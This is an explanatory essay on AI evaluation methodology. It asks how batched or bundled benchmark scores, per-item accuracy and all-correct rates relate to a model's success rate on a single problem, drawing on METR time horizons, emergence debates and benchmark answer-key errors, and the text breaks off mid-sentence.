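# Whether batched evaluation scores reveal single-instance capability of AI models

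## What a batched score is and what it might say about one instance

Researchers find out what an AI model can do mainly through benchmarks, which are collections of problems with known answers. An evaluator gives the problems to the model, compares its answers with the key and publishes a score. The score nearly always describes performance on many problems, but readers often want to know whether the model can do one of them, such as solve a particular equation or classify a particular review. Inferring this from the score requires assumptions.

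The premises are more doubtful when evaluators put many problems into a single prompt, because the score then depends on both how well the model solves each problem and how well it handles many at once.

### Ten equations, run separately or together

An instance is one problem with its own answer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, use the word for a single data entry, such as a film review, a sentence or a number. A batch is a set of k instances that an evaluator scores together, and k is the batch size. The following ten equations, each to solve for x, make a batch with k = 10:

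1. x + 7 = 12
2. 3x = 27
3. 2x − 5 = 9
4. 4x + 3 = 19
5. x/2 + 1 = 5
6. 5x − 8 = 2x + 1
7. 7 − x = 1
8. 3(x − 2) = 24
9. 6x + 4 = 16
10. x² = 121, with x positive

The answers are 5, 9, 7, 4, 8, 3, 6, 10, 2 and 11, and they add up to 65.

With separate runs, the evaluator calls the model ten times. Each call contains the instruction and one equation, so the model solves equation 8 without seeing the other nine. The evaluator combines the answers into a batch only afterwards.

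With a bundled prompt, a single call contains the instruction and all ten equations, and the model writes all ten answers in one output. When it answers equation 8, its context includes the whole list and its own answers to the first seven. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, call giving each problem its own prompt single-problem prompting and bundling them multi-problem prompting. The prompt in their reasoning tests has a plain layout, with a "Questions" header, the problems labelled Q1, Q2 and so on, and an "Answers" header for the model to write under. "Batch" here means packing many items into one prompt. It does not mean the server-side grouping of different users' requests, or the discounted asynchronous service that *PromptPack* (2026), a paper on labelling advertisements with language models, distinguishes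 from such packing.

Some multi-problem prompts contain problems that depend on each other. *R-Horizon* (2025), a benchmark for long chains of reasoning, replaces a number in one maths problem with a variable defined by the answer to the previous problem. In the list above, for example, equation 2 might become 3x = v, where v is 22 more than the answer to equation 1. A model that got equation 1 wrong would then almost certainly get equation 2 wrong, however good it was at equations of that form. Results on such chains are therefore evidence about single problems only if the analysis accounts for this dependence.

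### Why evaluators bundle

The oldest motive for batching is cost. Every call repeats the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question, so bundling b problems means paying for those instructions once instead of b times. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3 models. When the models sorted news items by topic one at a time, the system prompt made up about 59.5% of the cost; in bundles of sixteen, its share fell to 8.4%. For grade-school maths problems, the share fell from 90.1% to 53.2% in bundles of eight. If the remaining cost per problem stays constant, those shares imply that batching lowers the total cost by about 56% for the news items and 79% for the maths. Xu and colleagues have commercial services in mind, but an evaluator running thousands of problems also pays for the repeated prompts.

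Another motive is to get more use out of benchmarks that have become too easy. Once the best models all score close to 100% on single problems, the benchmark no longer separates them, and writing harder problems takes expert labour. Combining existing problems takes much less work, and *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine reasoning benchmarks. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) consists entirely of composite problems, each with two to thirteen subproblems from fields such as coding, mathematics and web search. When the test was released in mid-2026, the leading model, GPT-5.5, scored 43.3%. Here too some subproblems need the answers to others, so this is not a score on a batch of unrelated instances.

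Batching can also make a test more realistic, because people do paste many items into a chat window at once. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in several film reviews and wants to know how many are positive. A technically minded user might write a script that sends the reviews one by one, but many users would not, and a test with one review per prompt does not measure their experience.

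An evaluator who bundles problems to save money wants the same scores that separate runs would have given, whereas one who bundles to make a saturated benchmark useful again needs the scores to change, since they would otherwise stay near the ceiling. So it helps to know why the evaluator bundled before reading a bundled score as a statement about single problems.

### Three scores from one set of answers

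In a batch of k instances, cᵢ is 1 if the model's answer to the i-th instance is right and 0 if it is wrong. Per-item accuracy on the batch is (c₁ + … + c_k)/k. Wang and colleagues use this measure and call it per-problem accuracy. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) also uses it, for prompts that contain one to ten problems and an instruction to skip any problem on which the model makes no progress. That instruction is sensible under this score, because skipping one problem in a batch of ten loses only a tenth of the marks.

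The all-correct rate is stricter. A batch scores c₁ × … × c_k, which is 1 if every answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the rate is the average of these scores over many batches. *R-Horizon* uses this metric and calls it all-or-nothing scoring. A batch with even one skipped problem scores 0. A model that makes exactly one mistake in every batch of ten has a per-item accuracy of 90% and an all-correct rate of zero.

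An evaluator can also check only a combined total. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the model has to report only an aggregate, such as the number of positive reviews or the sum of the answers to several arithmetic problems, and it passes if the aggregate is right. For the ten equations, the model would have to report 65. The table shows four possible outcomes for a model that reports ten answers and their total.

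| What goes wrong | Per-item accuracy | All correct? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | Yes | 65, right |
| Only the addition | 100% | Yes | 64, wrong |
| Equation 8 (9 instead of 10) | 90% | No | 64, wrong |
| Equation 8 (9 instead of 10) and equation 3 (8 instead of 7) | 80% | No | 65, right |

A check of the total can therefore err both ways. Chen and colleagues observed the case in the second row when they also asked for the individual answers: in some outputs, every individual answer was right but the aggregate was wrong. Errors that cancel, as in the last row, seem unlikely in sums of large numbers. They are more likely in counting tasks, where misreading one positive review as negative and one negative review as positive leaves the count correct. Of the three scores, the total is the least direct measure of performance on any one instance, because it also depends on whether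 the model adds up the answers correctly.

### What "can solve one" may mean

Single-instance capability is the model's chance of solving one instance on its own. That definition leaves open which instance, and under what limits.

A reader may mean an instance drawn at random from some pool. The chance that the model solves it then depends on both the model and the pool. Adding harder equations to the pool lowers that chance, even though the model has not changed. This is the natural claim for someone who will send the model many similar problems and cares about how many it solves.

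A claim about a given instance is about one particular problem, such as equation 8. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve equation 8 on one attempt and miss it on the next. The equation therefore has its own success rate, the share of attempts on which the model solves it. Someone with only one problem to solve wants to know that problem's rate, and the average for the pool may be a fair estimate of it or a very bad one.

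The most demanding claim is about the hardest instance, the one in the pool on which the model does worst. Any guarantee for the whole pool has to hold for that instance. A reader needs this claim when a single failure would be serious and someone else, perhaps an adversary, picks the problem.

Each of these claims also needs a budget, a limit on the time the model may take or the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) it may use. Bundling problems can considerably change how many tokens a model uses, even when nobody sets a new limit. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) ran two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, on 13 benchmarks. The models used an average of 2,950 reasoning tokens per problem when given problems one at a time, but only 710 in bundles of fifteen. The bundled score therefore reflects about a quarter of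 the reasoning the models would use on a problem alone. That score may even be the more relevant one for the claim that a model can solve a problem within 1,000 tokens, but separate runs are clearly better evidence that it can solve the problem with as many tokens as it wants to use.

### Success as evidence of ability, failure as evidence of inability

Someone who sees a model solve a batch of problems may infer that it can solve one of them when given it alone, and someone who sees it fail the batch may infer that it cannot. These inferences need different premises, so a reason to doubt one is not necessarily a reason to doubt the other.

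If a model solves equation 8 in a separate run, it has already succeeded on equation 8 alone, and the only worry is luck. If it solves equation 8 in a bundled prompt, we can infer that it could do so alone only by assuming that the other nine equations gave it no help that it needed. Srivastava and colleagues give some reason to doubt that assumption. They report that the models picked up patterns from earlier problems in a bundle and applied them to harder ones later on. They also found that a model working on a single problem sometimes kept doubting an answer it already had until its token budget ran out, and the run then counted as wrong. Average accuracy in their tests was 75.0% for problems alone and 78.2% in bundles of fifteen. The gain is modest, and about a quarter of it comes from one model on one dataset (DeepSeek-R1 on SciTab, a test of scientific claims, where accuracy rose from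 71% to 97%), but it is enough to show that we cannot take for granted that a model can solve a problem alone because it solved it in a bundle.

A failed batch shows that a model cannot handle a given instance only if the model would also have failed on that instance alone. Chen and colleagues designed their tests so that this premise is false, keeping only instances that every model under comparison had answered correctly alone. When a model fails on one of these batches, the cause must lie in handling many instances, including adding up the answers, so the failures don't show that the model cannot judge a single review. All-correct scoring adds another problem even when the instances are run separately, because a failed batch may contain nine right answers and one wrong one, and the score does not identify the wrong one.

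A failed batch seems to be weaker evidence than a passed batch about whether a model can solve a single problem. A model can fail a batch because it mislabels an item or reaches its output limit before the last answer, and neither has much to do with whether it can solve 3(x − 2) = 24.

### Is a thousand problems one long task?

Whether a large batch amounts to a harder kind of task matters in practice for measuring time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, rates them on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts success half the time. If batches counted as single tasks, anyone could make a 1,000-hour task by combining 1,000 one-hour maths problems, and a model that completed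 them would seem to have an enormous time horizon.

METR instead calls the stack "a 1-hour task done 1000 times", because it defines a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. The stack is easy to split, since a thousand people or a thousand parallel calls to a model could each take one problem. METR treats a search for needles in a 10-million-word haystack the same way. Its contrasting example is debugging a complex system, where each repair brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

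METR's argument seems right about task length. By the same reasoning, the ten equations are a very short task done ten times, and a score on them is evidence about very short tasks. But the argument depends on being able to split the work, as separate runs do. A bundled prompt with no tools prevents this, so the model has to solve every problem in one output. The argument also leaves out reliability. To get all 1,000 problems right, a model can't make a single mistake in 1,000 attempts, and no single one-hour problem requires that.

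### The running example

Suppose an evaluator draws many batches of k = 10 problems from a pool and reports only that a model got all ten right in 35% of them (the all-correct rate). A quick calculation, which rests on some assumptions, converts this to a success rate of about 90% on one problem, though many readers will take 35% as a poor result. The evaluator doesn't say whether the model saw the ten problems together or in ten separate calls, or how much their difficulty varied. What does the 35% show about the model's chance of solving one problem?

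## What an average over many instances says about one of them

The 35% in the running example is an all-correct rate. Per-item accuracy is easier to interpret, at least with separate runs, where no instance can affect the model's answer to another. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 equations, each given in a separate run. Under two conditions, 90% is the right estimate of its chance of solving another equation picked at random, but it can be badly wrong for a particular equation.

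### The chance on a random instance

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) treats a task as a set of instances together with a distribution from which evaluators sample them. For example, finding a way through a maze is a task, and each maze is an instance. A model's performance on an instance is its expected score on that instance. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, this is the model's success rate on instance i, written pᵢ.

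When someone draws an instance at random and runs the model on it once, chance enters twice, in the choice of instance and in the model's attempt. The overall chance of success is the average of pᵢ over the distribution:

μ = E[pᵢ]

An evaluator who draws n instances at random, runs the model once on each and averages the results gets an unbiased estimate of μ. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(μ(1 − μ)/n), or about 0.9 percentage points for 900 right answers out of 1,000. This holds however much the difficulty varies, even in a pool that mixes trivial equations with impossible ones.

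Using an average score to estimate a model's chance of success on one new instance requires that the evaluator sampled the test instances at random and that the new instance comes from the same distribution. Random sampling is often doubtful, because developers choose problems for a purpose. A main author of METR's time-horizon paper writes that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two, and accepts that this could bias the selection.

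An average score can mislead when it is applied to problems from a different distribution. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports one model's scores on several benchmarks that supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems), 61.8% on the easier half of an olympiad benchmark and 13.3% on the harder half. Each figure may be a good estimate for a random problem from its own benchmark, but none is much use as an estimate for maths problems in general.

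### Why a particular instance may be different

A model that averages 90% on the ten equations may have a 90% chance of solving each one, or it may always solve nine of them and never solve equation 8, 3(x − 2) = 24. The average is the same in both cases, so someone who needs the answer to equation 8 can't infer from it how likely the model is to solve that equation. We can read the average as the model's chance on a given instance only if we assume that the chance is the same for every instance (the equal-difficulty assumption).

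Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. They say that this figure does not allow an informed estimate for individual problems from the exam. That is slightly too strong, because 79.8% is a reasonable estimate of the model's chance of solving a problem we know nothing else about. But the estimate is the same for the easiest and hardest problems in the exam, and anyone who has read the problem can probably make a better one.

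GPT-5's success rates varied widely even among tasks of similar length. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. According to METR, its performance therefore lay between reliably solving half of all two-hour tasks and having a 50% chance on each.

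Suppose for illustration that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task in the middle third. Its average is then 50%, the same as for a model with a 50% chance of succeeding at every task. The table compares the two models.

| Event | Every task at 50% | A third at 100%, a third at 50%, a third at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try at a random task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a second try at that task, after a success | 50% | 83% |
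| Success on a second try at that task, after a failure | 50% | 17% |
| Six successes in six tries at that task | 1.6% | 34% |
| Six successes on six different random tasks, one try each | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The 34% comes almost entirely from tasks that the model always solves. They contribute 1/3, the impossible tasks contribute nothing, and the middle third adds 1/3 × (1/2)⁶, or about half a percentage point. As the last row shows, a single try at each of many tasks cannot distinguish the two models, because they differ only when the same task is tried again. In the unequal case, someone with one task to do can therefore learn a lot from a single trial run, which moves the estimated chance of success from 50% to 83% after a success or 17% after a failure.

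METR's thirds are rough estimates. METR normally runs a model six times per task, and a model with a true success rate of 90% on a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time, so some of the tasks GPT-5 "always" solved are probably ones it would sometimes fail. METR's suite also has few tasks of this length.

A much larger set of runs points the same way. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, analysed repeated attempts by AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. One collection holds 67,074 runs of the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B on 6,306 software tasks, or between ten and eleven runs per task on average. The model failed in 52.1% of the runs. If a model has success rate q on a task, the chance that r attempts include both a success and a failure is

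1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

If q were 0.479 on every task, ten attempts would give a mixed record on 99.8% of tasks, and even three attempts would give one on 75%. Only 27.6% of the tasks actually had mixed records, so the equal-difficulty assumption is clearly false for these tasks.

### Recovering METR's horizons from averages

METR's time horizon may not avoid this problem, even though METR fits it to the results on individual tasks and takes their length into account. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* gives reason to doubt that the horizon adds much to a plain average.

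METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer. The curve is defined by its slope and by the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The post recalculated each model's horizon from only its overall accuracy and the task lengths, without the record of which tasks it had solved, and fixed the slope at 0.7 for every model. With the slope fixed, a longer horizon raises the predicted success rate on every task, so each accuracy corresponds to exactly one horizon. These horizons showed the same exponential growth over time as METR's own.

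The trend therefore shows little about which tasks the models solved. Under this calculation, two models with the same accuracy would get the same horizon even if one solved only the long tasks and the other only the short ones. But that doesn't make the trend an artefact of the logistic curve. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that other curves also produce exponential growth. The employee attributed the growth to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. The employee added that longer tasks are fairly consistently harder for models, so it is reasonable to summarise a model by one number.

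That reply seems right about the trend, but the summary is still poor for a single task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon of 59 minutes implies a success rate below 50% on tasks of one to two hours, but its actual rate was about 60%, give or take 15 points. It solved none of the tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. There were only six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests, so the failures may have more to do with subject than length. When another commenter left out the suite's very short tasks, length accounted for only about half of the variation in average success from task to task.

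### Repeated runs of the same instance

The direct remedy is to run the model several times on each instance and report a success rate for each. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an agent that made ten attempts at each of two repair tasks from Django, a web framework. It solved one task nine times and the other once. The average over all 20 runs is 50%, which is far from its success rate on either task.

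Ten runs still give only a rough estimate. With nine successes in ten, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. That is precise enough to distinguish the two Django tasks, but not to conclude that the model solves either one reliably.

With a fixed number of runs, an evaluator can repeat instances or test new ones, and the better choice depends on the claim. In the illustration with three equal groups of tasks, 60 runs on 60 different tasks estimate the overall average with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Six runs on each of ten tasks give a standard error of 13.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the evaluator happened to draw. An evaluator interested in a randomly drawn instance does better with new instances, while one who wants to know about particular instances has to repeat them.

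*CWE-bench (2026)*, a security benchmark for AI agents, shows what reporting by instance can look like. Every agent made four attempts at each of 250 tasks. The results then went into a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on a single scale. An agent with ability θ has this chance of solving a task with difficulty b:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

In the Rasch model, an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chances were 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents. Even the strongest agent had a predicted chance below 50% on 66 of the 250 tasks. The chart shows every task at its estimated difficulty and marks those that every agent always solved and those that no agent ever solved. A reader can learn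 much more about a given task from such a chart than from an average, though the model assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for all agents.

### Predicting success on an instance without running it

Repeated runs are expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an average evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, at $350 to $500, so ten runs per task would cost thousands of dollars. Runs also don't help with a problem that no model has tried yet. Several groups have therefore tried to predict success from the problem itself.

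Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much a problem demands of a model, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. One rubric, volume, covers the extra difficulty of packing many simple problems into one instance. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then trained a simple classifier for each of 15 models to predict whether the model would succeed on an instance, based on the instance's ratings and how hard its answer is to guess.

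In their preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) measured their predictions of a model's success on each instance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. They report an average of 0.84 for new instances of familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Using the model's average accuracy as the prediction gives 0.5, because every instance then gets the same number. The predicted chances were also close to the observed frequencies, with an average gap of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

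Microsoft's *ADeLe* page, a summary of this work for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two, so the page may be using "accuracy" loosely to mean AUROC. If it does mean the share of correct predictions, the baseline for GPT-4o is 71%, the accuracy of always predicting that it will succeed.

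These models are no longer current, and the method may work less well on stronger ones unless the battery gains harder problems. Zhou and colleagues already found too few very difficult instances to challenge the best models of early 2025. Reasoning models were also noticeably less predictable on new benchmarks.

For coding agents, Ge and colleagues predicted a task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the reference solution and the tests. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.841 for this method on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 0.786 when the predictor uses only the problem statement. These figures look as good as the rubric result, but they pool the results of many agents, so a predictor can score well by separating strong agents from weak ones, even if it can't tell hard tasks from easy ones.

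Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, measured how large this effect can be, using results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. Assigning the same difficulty to every task still gave an AUROC of 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave 0.806, although this cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. They therefore preferred to check whether predicted difficulty ranked the tasks within a benchmark in the same order as measured difficulty. Their best predictor reached a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, but only 0.23 on benchmarks not seen in training.

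Zhou and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each model, so differences between models can't inflate their figures. But their instances come from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, and some of the 0.84 may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. Predictions for individual instances are clearly better than an average alone. It is less certain how much better they are within a single benchmark, where a reader of its score would need them.

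Even a perfect predictor of this kind would give only a success rate. In the Django example, someone who knew the success rates of both tasks could predict the 20 outcomes with an AUROC of 0.9, but could not say which of the ten attempts at the easier task would fail.

### How many instances a claim of reliability needs

A success rate of 90% is too low for many uses, and a reader may want evidence that a model almost never fails. If the model fails on a fraction f of random instances, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 4.9% for f = 1% and n = 300. An evaluator who sees 300 successes in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 instances. Ten correct answers to the ten equations would only show, with the same confidence,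 that the failure rate is at most 26%.

A single failure among the 300 instances raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The 300 must also be separate random draws, since running 30 instances ten times each cannot reveal failures on any others. The bound applies to a randomly drawn instance, so it does not rule out consistent failure on particular ones. A model that always fails on one instance in 200 has a 22% chance of passing the whole test.

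The METR author gives a similar estimate for a 99% time horizon, which would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths to measure. A narrower set could miss the kind of task the model fails in real use. The suite in METR's original paper had about 170 tasks across all lengths. The current suite is larger, but METR still reports horizons only at 50% and 80%.

### Wrong answer keys

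At this level of reliability, mistakes in the benchmark matter as much as mistakes by the model. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that never errs will appear to fail about six of 300 instances, and its chance of a perfect score is 0.2%. The METR author warns that errors on this scale would make every model's measured 99% horizon zero. To measure that horizon, the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%.

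Older benchmarks fall far short of that standard. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 of them to produce "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score is possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. One question in SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the key gave the answer as 2.

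Researchers checked a sample of 300 SVAMP questions, removed 27, and corrected the answers to three others. The models they tested averaged 18.8 apparent errors on the original sample and 4.3 on the cleaned one, so faults in the benchmark caused about three quarters of the apparent errors. Some faults probably remain, because the method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the answer key.

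The errors that remained after the cleaning were real and unevenly spread. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 5 of 274 cleaned GSM8K questions wrong, an accuracy of about 98%. But Vendrow and colleagues show it failing a grade-school problem about 4,422 pupils and buses with six seats each. The model correctly divided to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738, although 737 was already a whole number. The researchers wrote similar problems and found that when the right answer was a prime number, as 737 nearly is (it equals 11 × 67), the model made the same mistake 20% of the time. Its chance of success on problems of that kind was therefore at most about 80%, which could not be inferred from the 98% average.

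## From the rate of fully correct batches to the success rate on one instance

An evaluator who publishes only an all-correct rate leaves readers to work out how often the model solved individual instances. The simplest way is to take a root. Suppose the model has the same chance p of solving each of k instances, and success on one does not change its chance on another. It then solves all k with probability pᵏ, so if a is the all-correct rate,

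p = a^(1/k)

In the running example, 0.35^(1/10) is about 0.900, which is where the estimate of 90% comes from.

Taking the tenth root shrinks the sampling error. If the 35% comes from 100 batches, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, giving a range of 26% to 44%. The tenth roots of those limits are 87% and 92%, so more batches would improve the estimate only a little. The main risk is that the premises of the calculation are false.

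Under the formula, a small change in accuracy on each instance can produce a much larger change in the all-correct rate. With ten instances per batch, an accuracy of 80% on each instance gives an all-correct rate of 11%, 95% gives 60%, and 99% gives 90%.

### Exact-match scoring and apparent jumps

This steepness matters in a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent jumps in ability come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Exact-match scoring accepts an answer only if every token is right. For an answer of L digits, the chance of a match is roughly pᴸ, where p is the chance of getting one digit right.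 As p rises steadily, the exact-match score of a long answer stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply.

They tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance, the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn an answer into the right one. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading. The power formula explains only the exact-match cases, because a multiple-choice score jumps when the model starts giving the right option a higher probability than the wrong one it previously ranked first.

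Other researchers dispute how much scoring explains. The 2022 paper had already found that the jumps remained under partial-credit measures on three text-generation tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some jumps also remain under the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. If the correct answer is 1,998, an answer of 2,998 differs by only one symbol but is off by 1,000. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

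The argument is stronger for batches of separate problems than for the digits of one answer, because a model that gets one of ten equations wrong has still solved the other nine, while one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. A rise in the all-correct rate on a ten-equation batch from 11% to 60% may therefore reflect only a rise in per-item accuracy from 80% to 95%.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one missed carry can make more than one digit wrong. They needed only the rough shape of the curve, but converting a single all-correct rate into a success rate on one instance relies much more heavily on independence.

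### When some instances are harder than others

Suppose the evaluator uses the same ten equations every time, in separate runs, and the model's chances of solving them are p₁ to p₁₀. If the runs are independent, the all-correct rate is the product of the ten chances. The tenth root of that rate, 90.0%, is the geometric mean of the chances. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean, so the mean per-item accuracy is at least 90.0%.

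To find the upper limit, take two equations with chances p and q, both below 1, and change them to pq and 1. The product stays the same, but the sum rises, because

1 + pq − p − q = (1 − p)(1 − q) > 0

Repeating this step eventually gives nine equations at 100% and one at 35%, for a mean of 93.5%. Differences between the equations therefore make the root estimate too low by at most 3.5 points. The estimate can be much further off for a single equation, since the model's chance of solving equation 8, for example, could be anything from 35% to 100%.

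If the evaluator instead draws ten new instances at random for each batch, the root estimate is exactly right for a random instance, however much the difficulty varies. The chances p₁ to p₁₀ are then independent random quantities with the same average μ, and the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[p₁ × … × p₁₀] = μ¹⁰

A model that always solves 90% of the pool and never solves the other 10% gets all ten right in 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, of its batches. A model with a 90% chance on every problem gets the same score. So as long as the evaluator draws the instances independently, a claim about a random instance doesn't require assuming that all problems are equally difficult.

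### When a whole batch shares something

Without independence, the 35% fixes very little. Fully correct batches contribute an accuracy of 100%, and the other 65% of batches can contribute anything from no right answers to nine out of ten. The mean per-item accuracy therefore lies between

0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0 = 35%

and

0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 93.5%

These limits follow from counting alone. The upper limit is unchanged because, in the best case, each failed batch still contains only one mistake.

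An ordinary model can have a per-item accuracy far below the root estimate. Suppose 43% of the batches come from a topic on which the model solves 98% of problems, and 57% from a topic on which it solves 40%. Batches from the easy topic are fully correct 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and those from the hard topic almost never are. The overall rate of fully correct batches is 0.43 × 0.82, or 35%. The tenth root of 35% is 90%, but the mean per-item accuracy is only 65%, so the root estimate is 25 points too high.

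Unlike in the previous case, all ten instances in a batch come from the same topic. The problems within a batch are still independent, but their chances of being solved rise and fall together from one batch to the next. The all-correct rate is the average of the tenth powers of the batch accuracies, which is never lower than the tenth power of their average. Variation between batches can therefore only raise the root estimate.

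In a milder version, each batch has its own accuracy, drawn from a smooth distribution (the beta distribution), with a chosen correlation between two results in the same batch. The table compares several situations in which 35% of batches are fully correct.

| Situation | Mean per-item accuracy |
|---|---|
| One equation at 35%, nine at 100%, independent | 93.5% |
| Every instance at 90%, independent | 90% |
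| Correlation of 0.1 within batches | 86% |
| Correlation of 0.3 within batches | 77% |
| 43% of batches at 98%, 57% at 40% | 65% |
| No right answers at all in failed batches | 35% |

Tasks in real evaluations often have features in common, so their results may not be independent. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that tasks in the same family behave alike. It calls the assumption that all results are independent "certainly wrong", but adds that the success curves fitted under it may still be right. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) reports blocks of correlated tasks in METR's data even after allowing for task length. Ududec's model did not remove these correlations, and he could not identify their source.

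The formula still works for related tasks if the evaluator shuffles the whole pool before forming batches, but not if each batch comes from one family or one source. Shuffling doesn't help if something during the run affects the whole batch, such as a common prompt or a faulty server.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) checked METR's data for disturbances shared by runs of a task launched close together, which should make their results agree more often than those of runs launched at different times. Zhao found no clear sign of this, with an estimated excess correlation of −0.04 in one data release and 0.01 in the other. But in simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected it at most 13% of the time. In a batch of ten, a correlation of that size would lower the estimated success rate on one instance from 90% to 86%.

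### Ten attempts at one task

Researchers who test agents often report pass^k, which Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define for a given task as the probability that all k attempts succeed. A benchmark's pass^k is the average of this probability over its tasks. It resembles the rate of fully correct batches, but its k-th root is usually a bad estimate of average accuracy because repeated attempts at a task share that task's difficulty.

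In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on game logic, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 each solved 34.72% of tasks on an average attempt. GLM-5.2 solved 22.22% of the tasks in all three attempts, and Kimi-K3 solved 15.28%. The cube roots are 61% and 53%, so the formula would give GLM-5.2 nearly double its actual accuracy, and would give different accuracies for two models with the same average. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, shows the same pattern. On its 32 easy tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an average pass rate of 39.6% but solved seven tasks (21.9%) in all three attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the expected share would have been 6.2%.

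METR's data show a similar pattern. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An all-correct rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says whether a batch contains ten different problems or ten attempts at the same problem.

### What the root measures without independence

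The root still has a meaning when the answers depend on each other. Ududec, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes success on a long task as a product of conditional chances. For a batch, the product is

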